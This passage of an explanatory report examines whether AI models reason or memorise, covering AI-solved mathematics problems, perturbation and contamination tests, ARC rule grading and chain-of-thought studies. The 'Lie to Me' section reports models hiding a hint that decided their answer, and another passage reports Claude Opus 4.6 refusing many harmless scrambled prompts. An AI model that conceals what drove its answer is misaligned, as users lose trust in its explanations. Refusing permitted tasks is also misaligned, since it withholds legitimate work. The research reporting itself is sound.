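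Anthropic's researchers read the argument, confirmed it and improved its presentation. The company posted the five-page paper on 2 December with Claude as its author, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras. Go Check Yourself then rebuilt the Lean proof separately and ran it through three independent checkers, which all accepted it. The audit also confirmed that the formal statement was about Hilbert spaces and not just Banach spaces.

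### How many famous problems AI has solved

Individual successes could be lucky or carefully selected, so it is useful to count how many problems on a fixed list have been resolved. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. AI systems and mathematicians resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems in the six months to early December 2026, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four.

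The jump is just as striking even though the ranking measures how much mathematicians discuss a problem, not how hard it is, and AI companies have good reason to aim at famous problems. People also had good reason to try to solve famous problems, and they solved at most four a year.

djbinder also tested the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. If it were, the results would be weaker evidence of reasoning, because a program can sometimes find a counterexample just by trying a great many candidates. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. OpenAI's release of 6 October had about the same share, with 78 counterexamples among 372 problems. And some counterexamples take as much reasoning as a general proof. Nobody could find Claude's operator by trying cases, because showing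 that it works means ruling out a trap from infinitely many starting points.

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes earlier AI results as an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematical research, but notes that results vary in importance. The new count shows that such contributions are now common among problems that mathematicians often discuss.

### Known techniques in new combinations

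Even a new proof, which a model can't have memorized whole, can consist of parts it remembers. The proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the best case to examine because human experts have analyzed it. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Alexander Dunn calls it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", although mathematicians had long expected that a proof would require new concepts. According to Leech and colleagues, the paper containing the proof presents its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible.

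Graders saw something similar in First Proof, where the models were good at finding obscure references and trying familiar techniques in new settings. For one question, a model carried out a strategy that the mathematicians who posed it had thought of but found too tedious to carry out themselves.

One reply is that human mathematicians work this way too. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer repeats the common view that mathematicians have only a few tricks that they reuse. One of his own is to replace a geometric space with an object from a different branch of mathematics. He found this trick in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart", and he called those solutions deeply creative.

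This reply is convincing up to a point. If a proof needs five techniques out of a thousand, there are about eight trillion ways to choose them, even before considering how they fit together. A system that regularly finds a combination that works must have some way of identifying promising ones, and the fact that the techniques were already known doesn't explain how it does so.

But that judgement may depend heavily on knowledge. Models have absorbed far more published mathematics than any person could read, so they may more easily spot a connection between two distant fields. Psychologists would count much of this advantage as crystallised intelligence. Experiments with altered school problems better test how models cope when familiar methods stop working.

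Some results also seem to go beyond putting known parts together. One of the October papers is about whether a single procedure could determine, for every equation like *y*² = *x*³ − 2, if it has a solution in fractions. The problem had stayed open because nobody could find a certain kind of formula that picks out the whole numbers among the fractions. OpenAI's model found a proof that doesn't need the formula. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, writes of "clever new ideas" in the October papers and expects mathematicians to be able to use them for other purposes once they understand them.

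### Failed attempts

A proof could also come from a huge number of attempts, with a checker to pick out the one that worked. When OpenAI announced its first ten solutions in the summer, it said each had cost less than $2,000, but Willison (2026) noted that it hadn't revealed how many other problems it had spent that much on and failed to solve.

For its October release, OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to its model and reported results on 372, or about 9%. It described 63% of those results as full solutions, which is about 6% of the problems posed. Leech and colleagues put the average computing cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, including them would raise the cost to between about $1,000 and $11,000 per result.

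That is too little for a blind search or for a team of thousands of AI agents on each problem, which Leech and colleagues say OpenAI had used before. The average doesn't apply to the quasi-Riemann proof, which OpenAI produced outside its standard procedure. The success rate of 6% to 9% is for problems that people had tried and failed to solve, and human mathematicians also abandon most of their ideas. OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can't tell how the model selected a promising approach in the other cases.

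### Answers that a machine can check

Developers can train reasoning models most easily on problems whose answers a program can check, so a model might become extremely good at mathematics without improving much elsewhere. GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on questions about city scenes is consistent with this possibility.

The skill doesn't seem to depend on Lean checking each proof, though. Only 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean proof. Within four days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. More errors may still emerge, since those in long papers can take years to surface. But if the models couldn't judge an argument without a proof checker, mathematicians would probably have found many more mistakes straight away. First Proof also suggests this, since human experts graded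 the proofs there.

The results also cover most broad areas of mathematics, and some go beyond it. Alongside the local smoothing proof, OpenAI published a Lean-checked refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption in computer science about how slow any program must be on certain logic problems. It also announced a rigorous construction of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together, and is relying on experts, including a Nobel laureate in physics, to judge that work. All of these results involve formal reasoning from precise assumptions, so they are good evidence of general reasoning within mathematics and neighbouring subjects, but much weaker evidence about reasoning in medicine, law or tasks involving physical objects, such as a pile of boxes.

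The local smoothing proof is evidence of what a model can do alone, whereas the Riemann proof also involved an expert who knew where to look.

### Solving and understanding

On 11 September 2026, before most of these results, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, objected to the way AI companies were using open problems. Tao published their declaration on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). The signatories accept that models can solve major problems in many fields, but they argue that solving problems is only a tool for reaching conceptual understanding and a proxy for measuring it. 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026) reports their complaint at length.

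Before AI, solving a famous problem was a good proxy for gaining mathematical understanding, because the problem was usually out of reach until somebody had a new insight. Mathematicians then explained the proof to each other and simplified it until students could learn it. A company that trains models to produce solutions as fast as possible can get a solution without anyone understanding the proof, explaining it or simplifying it. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) quotes the mathematician William Thurston on the underlying view: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves."

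Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, expects these objections to become less convincing over time. He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that what counts as understanding has changed before. The human proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for instance, took decades and fills thousands of pages, and no individual can fully absorb it. He thinks mathematicians may have to work together to interpret what an AI produces, as they already do with some human proofs.

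The medallists are mainly concerned with what people understand, so their distinction doesn't count against the claim that models reason. A model can work out a correct answer to an unfamiliar problem even if nobody learns anything from it. But the distinction does affect how to interpret a list of solved problems as a measure of intelligence, because a solution no longer guarantees the insight that used to come with it.

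People can learn much more from some proofs than from others. Mathematicians can study Claude's operator in a five-page paper, and they have already found connections between old ideas in the quasi-Riemann proof. But they have to start from 17 million lines of code to study the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December for Thorne's talk about the proof.

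## Experiments that separate reasoning from memory

Unlike open problems, most test questions have known answers, which a model may have read during training. Researchers separate reasoning from memory mainly by changing the questions. In a perturbation test, they alter the names, numbers or rules of known problems and check whether the model still performs as well. In 2023 and 2024, such tests produced some of the best-known evidence against reasoning in language models. Stronger models have since done much better on similar tests, though many still do better on familiar material.

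### How memory can raise a score

Suppose a test gives a model a short text about the Apollo programme and asks how many years passed between President Kennedy's speech proposing a Moon landing (1961) and the landing itself (1969). The model is meant to find both dates in the text and subtract, but it could arrive at eight years in other ways. It may have seen this exact question with its answer. It may have practised so many questions of this form that it subtracts the first two dates it finds, whatever events they belong to. It may already know both dates and ignore the text. If it has a search tool, it may find a page that states the answer.

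A different change to the question exposes each of these shortcuts. Changing the dates makes a remembered answer wrong, and mentioning a third date first makes the familiar template fail. Setting the question in an invented space programme makes knowledge of the real Apollo programme useless, and a search can't find an answer that nobody has published.

Remembering a general procedure is different from remembering a particular answer. People also learn subtraction from others, and it works for any two dates. Nwadike and colleagues likewise warn against treating every correct recall as memorization. All solvers use memory, so a useful experiment tests whether what a model remembers still works when the problem changes.

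### A simple model of recall and reasoning

Suppose a model recalls the answers to a share *m* of the questions on a test and solves the rest at a success rate of *g*. Its score is then

*m* + (1 − *m*)*g*

On altered versions of the questions it has no answers to recall, so it scores *g*. If it scores 90% on the originals and 72% on the altered versions, then

*m* = (0.90 − 0.72) ÷ (1 − 0.72) ≈ 0.64

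The model recalled about 64 of the 100 original questions and solved about 26 of the other 36. A model that solves 72% of new questions could also have solved about 46 of the 64 it recalled, so memory added only about 18 points to its score.

The calculation assumes that the altered questions are exactly as hard as the originals, and that memory neither helps nor misleads the model on them. The result depends heavily on both assumptions, as the table shows for the same two scores.

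| What happens on the altered questions | Share recalled (*m*) | Success rate on the other originals (*g*) |
|---|---|---|
| They are equally hard, and memory has no effect | 64% | 72% |
| They are harder, costing any solver 6 points | 55% | 78% |
| They are equally hard, but the model repeats every remembered answer and gets it wrong | 18% | 88% |

In the last case, the model is a good solver with a recurring fault, but it scores the same as a weaker solver that got most of its answers from memory.

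The formula is also of little use for very strong models. The gap between the two scores is *m*(1 − *g*), so a model that solves 98% of new questions would lose only two points even if it had memorised every original answer. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2026) makes a related point about xiehouyu, Chinese sayings that pose a riddle and answer it, often with a pun. People did about equally well on obscure existing sayings and newly written ones. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also did about equally well on both, and it beat people on the new ones. It may have memorised many of the existing sayings, but it evidently could have done about as well on them without memorising any.

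### The tests of 2023 and 2024

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested GPT-4 and three other models on eleven tasks with changed rules. For example, the models added numbers in base nine, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and 35 + 46 makes 82 instead of 81. They also judged chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, and worked out chords for a guitar with retuned strings.

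The models usually did better than chance under the new rules but much worse than under the normal ones. In arithmetic, some went from nearly perfect accuracy to nearly zero. GPT-4 usually passed simple checks that it understood the rules, such as naming the next number in base 9, so misunderstanding can't explain most of its drop in accuracy. The models also did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, even though 9 and 11 are closer to the usual base 10. This suggests that their accuracy depended partly on how often they had seen a kind of sum.

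But the kinds of problem that GPT-4 handled best were generally the same under normal and changed rules. Wu and colleagues therefore concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist and that the difference between them is one of degree.

The researchers also recognised that the changed tasks may have been harder. Base eleven has an extra digit, and a musician asked for a note from a tune in an unusual key may first recall it in the usual key and then convert it, which adds a step. The researchers expected people to cope with the new rules if given enough time, but they did not test any people, so part of the drop in the models' scores may come from difficulty rather than memorised habits.

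*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested 25 models on arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. The Apple researchers turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular test, into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They also made some problems longer and added irrelevant remarks to others. One such remark, that some kiwis were small, led models to subtract those kiwis from the total. The table gives scores for three of the models, in per cent.

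| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing the names and numbers in the questions made almost no difference to GPT-4o's score. Gemma, a small open-weight model, lost about eight points, which would mean that it had recalled 38% of the original answers. That estimate is very uncertain because there were only 100 original questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues found the drops statistically significant for most models, but they acknowledge that the drops are not significant under a different test that Ivanova and colleagues had argued for.

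GSM-Symbolic suggested that models were incapable of genuine logical reasoning and instead copied the steps of problems they had seen. One reason was that scores fell faster and faster as problems became longer. Gemma's scores did, but o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored about as well on the longest problems as on the originals.

The tests with irrelevant remarks are better evidence for Mirzadeh and colleagues' view, because even o1-preview lost more than 15 points. In one problem, a customer buys school supplies at today's prices, and the question mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview calculated the total using last year's prices. Mirzadeh and colleagues give no human scores for comparison, and a pupil might also assume that everything in a school problem is relevant. Still, o1-preview plainly misread this question, which asked what the customer should pay now.

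### Reasoning models on altered problems

By late 2025, rewording a problem hardly changed the best models' scores. Kirtane, Khanna and Relan (2025), in *MathRobust-LV*, rewrote 130 fairly hard high-school problems as a teacher might, for example turning a problem about dog walkers into one about book collectors. They made four new versions of each problem and tested 34 models. GPT-5's score went from 97.7% to 96.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 96.1% to 96.3%. A model with 1.5 billion parameters lost 11.5 points.

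GPT-5 lost the equivalent of one question in 130. The formula would convert this to a recall rate of 25%, but that figure is almost meaningless when scores are so close to the maximum.

The numbers and answers in these problems stayed the same, so a model that recognized a reworded problem could still have given a remembered answer. A stable score shows that a model doesn't depend on particular words, but it is weaker evidence against recall than a stable score on GSM-Symbolic, where the answers changed.

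The same limitation applies to stranger alterations. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) scrambled problems from the AIME, an American mathematics contest, in thirteen reversible ways, such as spelling every word backwards or alternating the words of two problems. The prompt always explained how to undo the change. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro held up well, while the open-weight models' average accuracy fell by up to 54%. Claude Opus 4.6 was the only leading model that did not hold up well, because it refused to answer many of the scrambled prompts.

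Large drops in accuracy on this test may have causes other than memorisation. Golikov and colleagues also gave models several ordinary problems in a row and marked only the last. The open-weight models became less accurate as the series got longer, apparently because their earlier working interfered with the final problem. A model that has to write out a long decoding before starting the mathematics may lose accuracy for the same reason.

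Changed rules also seem to be less of an obstacle now than they were for GPT-4. *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (2026) reports that models were as accurate with new logical operators as with familiar ones if they could write enough before answering. The new operators were in part known functions under new names, so this change is milder than most that Wu and colleagues made.

Results for computer code are less favourable. *RepoReasoner* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven models could predict the result of a program spread over several files. All seven did worse when the researchers rewrote the inputs and outputs but kept the logic the same. Even when given every relevant file, the best model, DeepSeek-R1, predicted only 69.1% of results correctly. Memory had helped the models, but they also had trouble following the programs. Most of the models were from 2025, such as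 GPT-4.1-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and much stronger coding models have come out since.

### When memory misleads

A well-known riddle asks how a cowboy can ride into town on Friday, stay three days and ride out on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse's name. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the second Friday to Monday, which removes the puzzle because Monday is three days after Friday. They made 30 pairs of original and altered riddles and gave them to nine models and 100 people.

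The models got 84.9% of the real riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. People did better on the altered versions, getting 80.5% right compared with 50.5% of the real riddles. When models got an altered riddle wrong, their answer nearly always assumed a trick that wasn't there.

This experiment violates both assumptions behind the formula. The altered riddles were much easier than the originals, at least for people, and memory of the originals hurt the models on the altered versions. Fascendini and colleagues tested memory by giving each model the first 40% of every riddle and asking it to continue word for word. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version.

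Under the usual assumptions, the average scores would mean that the models had recalled 69% of the riddles. If every recalled riddle misled them, they would have recalled 34% and solved 77% of the rest. The true share recalled is probably between these figures, because a model can recall a riddle and still notice that it has been changed.

People gave inventive answers only 12% of the time, compared with 50% for the models, although both saw the same wording and the same mix of ordinary questions and real riddles. The difference therefore can't be explained just by the fact that asking "How is this possible?" about something ordinary invites a search for a trick. A more serious limitation is that none of the models used extended reasoning. They had to give an answer and a one-sentence explanation, while people had unlimited time. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 91% of all the questions correctly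 and usually recognised when there was no trick, so not all language models share this tendency.

### MemoReason: real and invented facts

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues published a more careful test, *MemoReason*, in September 2026. They took the introductions of 100 documents on well-known subjects, mostly from Wikipedia, and wrote twelve questions about each. They then made ten fictitious versions of every text by replacing the people, places, organisations, dates and numbers. In one version, a place called Velanthor gains its freedom in 1938 and a new council forms in 1949. A model asked how many years passed between the two events can't know the answer from anywhere but the text.

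The researchers checked that the invented names didn't exist, and the replacements followed rules that kept each text coherent. If a text gave 14 casualties, of whom 9 were injured and 5 died, the new numbers also had to add up. Events stayed in the same order, and lifespans stayed realistic. Each invented question therefore called for the same steps as the real one, so differences in difficulty should matter less here than in the earlier studies.

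A third of the questions had answers that changed with the text, as in the Velanthor example. Another third had the same answer in both versions, even though everything around it had changed. The rest could not be answered from the text, and the correct response was to say so.

All nine models did worse on the invented texts when the answers changed. On questions that required reasoning, they lost 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points, and every loss was statistically significant. When the answers stayed the same, the changes ranged from a loss of 6.0 points to a gain of 1.5, and only three models did significantly worse. Results on the unanswerable questions showed no clear pattern.

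The next table breaks down the questions whose answers changed. Arithmetic questions required a calculation, temporal questions required reasoning about dates or ages, and inference questions required some other deduction. Extractive questions only required the model to find the answer in the text.

| Question type | Range of losses (points) | Average loss (points) | Models with a significant loss |
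|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.4–7.2 | 4.9 | 6 of 9 |
| Temporal | 2.6–15.6 | 6.0 | 5 of 9 |
| Inference | 7.4–15.7 | 10.8 | 8 of 9 |
| Extractive | 1.9–9.3 | 5.5 | 6 of 9 |

The extractive questions need almost no reasoning, yet models' performance fell more on them than on arithmetic. Much of the overall drop may therefore come from trouble finding or reproducing unfamiliar facts rather than reasoning with them. Inference questions are the exception, with a drop nearly twice that of extractive questions. Tighidet and colleagues suggest that arithmetic questions follow patterns that models have trained on heavily, while inference questions vary too much for that. This is plausible, and it fits the concern that models reason best on the kinds of problems they trained on most.

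The models rarely gave the real-world answer to an invented question, which is the error one might expect from a model that relies on memory. Among wrong answers to reasoning questions, between 1.0% and 3.2% matched the original fact. The invented names may not have triggered recall of the real ones, so the researchers also tried keeping the real names and changing only numbers and dates. The figure was still no higher than 3.2% for any of the four models they tested.

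So knowledge of the real world seems to help models with real texts without misleading them much about invented ones. This fits the formula's assumptions better than the riddles did. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate model in the study, answered 95.7% of all questions correctly with real texts and 92.3% with invented ones, which gives an *m* of 44%. Claude did not necessarily recite 44% of its answers, because familiarity might instead make a text easier to follow, or help a model notice when its answer clashes with something it knows.

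Most of the models tested did slightly worse on texts that mixed real and invented names and numbers than on fully invented ones. Claude's accuracy was lowest, at 91.9%, when 80% of the names and numbers were invented. This could be because the text conflicted with what the models knew about the remaining real names, but the differences were under one point and may be due to chance.

Tighidet and colleagues ran OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of reasoning effort. More reasoning raised its scores, but it still scored higher on real texts.

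| Reasoning effort | Real texts | Invented texts | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90.8% | 87.7% | 3.1 |
| Medium | 94.3% | 89.9% | 4.4 |
| High | 92.7% | 88.3% | 4.4 |

Medium effort was best for both kinds of text. The gap between them didn't change significantly, so the results don't show that reasoning made the model more dependent on memory. A comparison of two versions of OLMo-3-7B, one trained to reason at length, gave a similar result. On reasoning questions, the reasoning version scored 15.0 points higher with real texts and 12.6 points higher with invented ones, so most of the benefit of learning to reason carried over to facts the model could not have known.

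The study didn't include any model as strong as GPT-6 or Claude Fable. The drops in performance were also modest compared with what the models could still do. Claude correctly answered more than nine in ten questions about people and places that don't exist, which it couldn't have done by recalling facts.

### Finding test questions in the training data

Researchers can also look for contamination directly by searching the training data for the test questions, but most companies don't publish that data. Outsiders have to rely on indirect signs, such as better scores on questions published before a model's training ended than on later ones, or on published puzzles than on unpublished ones, as in some IQ tests of models.

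Another sign of memorization is a model's ability to complete a question from its opening words, which is strong evidence that the text was in its training data. In the riddle experiment, models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word, and the models that remembered more riddles also solved more of them. A model that fails this test may still have learned the answer from a paraphrase or a discussion without being able to recite the question.

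A correct answer given without any working may also come from memory. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) stopped three small reasoning models from writing a chain of thought and asked for immediate answers to grade-school problems in eleven languages. In English and several other widely used languages, the models were right about a fifth of the time on the first attempt. They could have remembered the answers or, since the problems were easy, worked them out internally.

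To separate reasoning from memory, Liu and colleagues took the questions that a model had answered correctly, without writing out its working, in at least one of ten attempts. They changed one number in each question so that the old answer should be wrong. They also paraphrased each original question without changing its answer. A model that remembers answers should tend to repeat the old one after the number changes, while a model that works them out should adjust to the new number and still answer the paraphrased question correctly.

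Without writing out its reasoning, the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, still gave the old answer to 32% of the edited English questions in at least one of ten attempts. With written reasoning, this fell to 20%. It solved 81% of the paraphrased questions without written reasoning and 99% with it. Some memorisation is likely, but the 32% and 20% figures exaggerate it, because a model has more chances to give the old answer in ten attempts and about 10% of the edited questions had the same answer as before. For most of the questions, correct answers given without written reasoning were not simply remembered.

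Researchers with access to the training data can trace an answer back to the documents that influenced it. Laura Ruis and colleagues did this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). For two models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, they estimated how strongly each document in a large sample of the training data had influenced particular answers. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer. For simple mathematics problems, they usually didn't contain the answer, but many showed how to solve that type of problem with a formula or code. The same documents tended to influence the answers to many problems of the same type.

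This is good evidence that those models had learned procedures and not just answers. But the tasks were simple, and the models are now old. A procedure learned from a document can also be narrow, so the result doesn't show how far the models could adapt it to unfamiliar problems.

Tighidet and colleagues tried a cruder form of tracing with the reasoning version of OLMo-3-7B, counting how often the real names in each text occurred in the model's training data. If familiarity explained the model's advantage on real texts, the advantage should have been bigger for texts with more common names, but they found no clear relationship. The correlation was −0.10, and the margin of error included zero. Average name frequency is only a rough measure of what a model has learned about a subject, so this result doesn't rule out an effect of training, but the cause of the advantage remains unexplained.

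### Search tools and long context

AI systems can also draw on memory outside the model. Many can search the web, and their context, the text they can take in at once, may hold several books. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, proposes a way to score AI systems against human abilities. It argues that web search and long contexts can hide missing abilities, and calls such workarounds "capability contortions".

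One of their examples is long-term memory. A person who joins a project remembers next month what they learned this month. A language model's connections normally stay fixed after training, so it keeps nothing from one conversation to the next unless the software supplies it again. Developers can make the system seem to remember by putting the project's whole history into the context each time. Hendrycks and colleagues regard this as using a large working memory to make up for an inability to store new experience. This method is expensive, and it fails when a task depends on weeks of accumulated experience.

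The other main example is search. A model that can't reliably recall what it learned in training may state falsehoods with confidence. Looking facts up reduces these errors, but it doesn't improve the model's own recall or give it a lasting memory of its experience.

One reply is that a system should be judged with its tools. People use notebooks, libraries and calculators, and nobody concludes that they can't reason. If a system reliably finds the facts it needs and draws the right conclusion, its users have little reason to care where they were stored. Chollet's acceptance of general-purpose memory settings for ARC-AGI-3 is consistent with this view.

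The reply is convincing for claims about what a system can do in practice, but not for the claim that a model can learn from experience as people do, because the tools replace that ability. GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores with and without OpenAI's memory features are both accurate, but a reader who sees only the higher one could easily overestimate what the model can do on its own.

Search causes a further problem for tests of reasoning, because the tool may return a worked solution to the test question. Someone else has then done the reasoning, just as if the solution had been in the training data. The model still has to reason if the tool returns only facts, such as the dates of two events when the question is how far apart they are. Testers can check for worked solutions by recording every page the model opens, which is far easier than finding out what was in its training data.

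## Evidence from how models reach their answers

A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. The same method turns 16/62 into 1/2, about twice the true value. Someone who marks only the first answer can't tell this pupil from one who divided the top and bottom by 16.

Models also get right answers by wrong methods. In Spatial-IQ, for example, they gave correct totals despite miscounting the visible or hidden boxes. Perturbation tests detect such methods indirectly, by changing a problem until the method fails. Researchers can also look for the method directly in a model's explanation, its chain of thought or its network activity.

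### The case for grading the process

Nwadike and colleagues argue that researchers can learn little from an overall score about why a model failed or whether its successes came from a method that will work again. They want evaluators to also grade the reasoning steps for validity and faithfulness.

The validity of a model's steps is easiest to check when a machine can do it, for instance by redoing the arithmetic, running a proof through a checker or replaying the commands the model gave to its tools. Otherwise, a person or another model has to judge the steps, and Nwadike and colleagues consider such judgments weaker evidence.

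To test faithfulness, researchers can change one step in a model's written reasoning and see whether the answer changes with it. Suppose a model writes that three tickets cost £36, adds a £10 fee and answers £46. A researcher replaces the £36 with £30 and lets the model continue. If it now answers £40, it was using the written figure. If it still answers £46, it may not have been using the figure, or it may have corrected the error.

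Reasoning doesn't have to be written down. Nwadike and colleagues point to the physicist Stephen Hawking, who could reason as well as ever after he lost his speech, though other people had less access to his reasoning. They argue for using written steps as evidence largely because outside researchers usually can't examine the inner workings of the leading models. So valid steps that the answer depends on are good evidence of reasoning, but missing or muddled steps are much weaker evidence against it.

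### The rules behind abstract puzzles

Melanie Mitchell's group applied this idea to puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-1. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested three reasoning models on ConceptARC, which has 480 test grids built around 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside". The models were asked to give the correct grid and to describe in words the rule that produced it. Their answers were compared with grids and rules from people in an earlier online study.

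The researchers sorted the rules into three classes: those the designers intended, unintended rules that still fit the examples, and rules that don't fit them. In one task, the top and bottom shapes disappear from each example, and a person wrote that the rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that stands for each colour, and removing the first two. This fits the examples, but the colour numbers are arbitrary labels, and the rule gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another task, where the answer is the colour in the middle, Claude Sonnet 4 got the right answer from an unintended rule about which colours were rarest.

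The table gives results, in per cent, for models that could also write and run Python code.

| Model | Correct grids (text) | Correct text grids with an unintended or wrong rule | Correct grids (images) | Intended rule found (images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 27 | 29.2 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 28 | 5.8 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 19 | 6.9 | 14.4 |

People, who saw only images, got 73% of the grids right. About 7% of their correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, but that figure is probably a little low because another 19% came with no rule or an unclear one. Excluding those grids raises the figure to 9%. If all of them had come with unintended or wrong rules, it would be about 26%, still slightly below o3's 27%.

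A rule counts as "intended" if it matches what the designers had in mind, so an unintended rule can still be a good one. But o3's unintended rules were less reliable than its intended ones. Judging by the published percentages, its intended rules produced the correct grid in 264 of 275 cases (96%), and its unintended rules in 76 of 137 (55%). Some of this difference may arise because unintended rules are more common on harder tasks. Even so, many of them fitted the examples by accident and failed on the next grid.

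Beger and colleagues acknowledge that the models received grids of digits and that people might also have used the digits if they had seen them, which weakens the comparison with people. The rule a model states may also differ from the method it used. The researchers found that the model's output grid matched its stated rule in more than 90% of the cases they checked, but a model could still have made up a matching rule afterwards.

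With images, the models' scores fell sharply, yet all three found the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid. They often got the size of the grid wrong, for example. Accuracy therefore overstated the models' ability to find the intended rules in text and understated it in images.

Beger and colleagues also ran a small test on a newer model, GPT-5.2, replacing the digits in ARC-AGI-1 tasks with symbols such as "?" and "&". Its average score over two runs fell from 79% to 65%. The puzzles were otherwise identical, so part of GPT-5.2's original score depended on familiarity with the digits, though it still solved most of the tasks without them.

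Nobody seems to have repeated the rule grading with models from late 2026, but Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) addressed the same problem in *ConceptARC at Scale* by creating 1,600 new tasks with ten test grids each. A rule that fits the examples by accident should fail on some of the ten. The best of eight open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of all grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the tasks but all ten in only 23%.

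If its errors had been spread at random, it would have solved all ten grids in only about 1% of the tasks, so it must have found a sound rule for a fair number of them. The share of tasks for which it found one is probably higher than 23%, because careless errors also spoil a perfect set. A solver that knows the rule but gets one grid in twenty wrong would solve all ten only about 60% of the time. All eight models are also far weaker than GPT-6 Astra, whose notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games described objects and mechanisms precisely.

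### What a chain of thought leaves out

A model's chain of thought can omit what determined its answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested this with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions. The models answered each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that the user favours a particular option. If the answer changed, the hint was very likely the cause, because the question was otherwise the same. Young then checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint.

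The models acknowledged the deciding factor at rates from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Even the model with the highest rate left it out about one time in ten. Young cites an earlier study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), that found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

In a keyword search, about 87.5% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the explanations accompanying the final answers. Users of many commercial models see only the final explanation, so they would usually not learn that the hint had mattered.

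The exact rates depend on who or what classifies the cases. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between models mean little.

The experiment also doesn't show that the written steps were useless. A model might take its answer from the hint and then work out a genuine argument for it, or the hint might influence the argument without being mentioned. These questions had only four options, so a model could often choose one without writing out any steps. That is much harder for problems that need a long series of steps.

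### How much a model can compute per word

A transformer does a huge number of calculations at once within each layer, but a calculation that needs the result of another has to happen in a later layer. The fixed number of layers therefore limits how many steps can follow one another in a single pass, though not the total number of calculations.

Many problems can be split into parts that are worked on at the same time. One person needs 63 additions in a row to add up 64 numbers, but a group can finish in six rounds by adding the numbers in pairs, which leaves 32 numbers, then 16, and so on. Extra people help much less on a treasure hunt in which each clue reveals where the next one is hidden. A transformer that has to answer at once can do many calculations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence, so theorists don't expect it to solve problems that need more than a certain number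 of steps, each depending on the last.

Nwadike and colleagues draw this limit from work by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, who describe it as a tradeoff for speed. Transformers are practical to train at large scale because they do so much of their work in parallel. State-space models, a rival design, seem to carry a running memory from word to word, but they have the same limit.

Writing out steps lets a model get past the limit of a single pass, because a model that writes 500 words gets 500 passes, one after another. If a problem is too long for a single pass and the model solves it without having memorised or guessed the answer, at least some of the written words must have helped compute the answer, though they may describe that computation badly. A strict cap on the number of words would bring the limit back.

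A language model that could in principle carry out a general procedure might instead learn a shortcut that works on short problems and fails on longer ones. Researchers have to test the trained model or look inside it to find out which it learned.

### Activity inside the network

Researchers have several ways of examining a network's activity, and these differ in what they can establish about cause.

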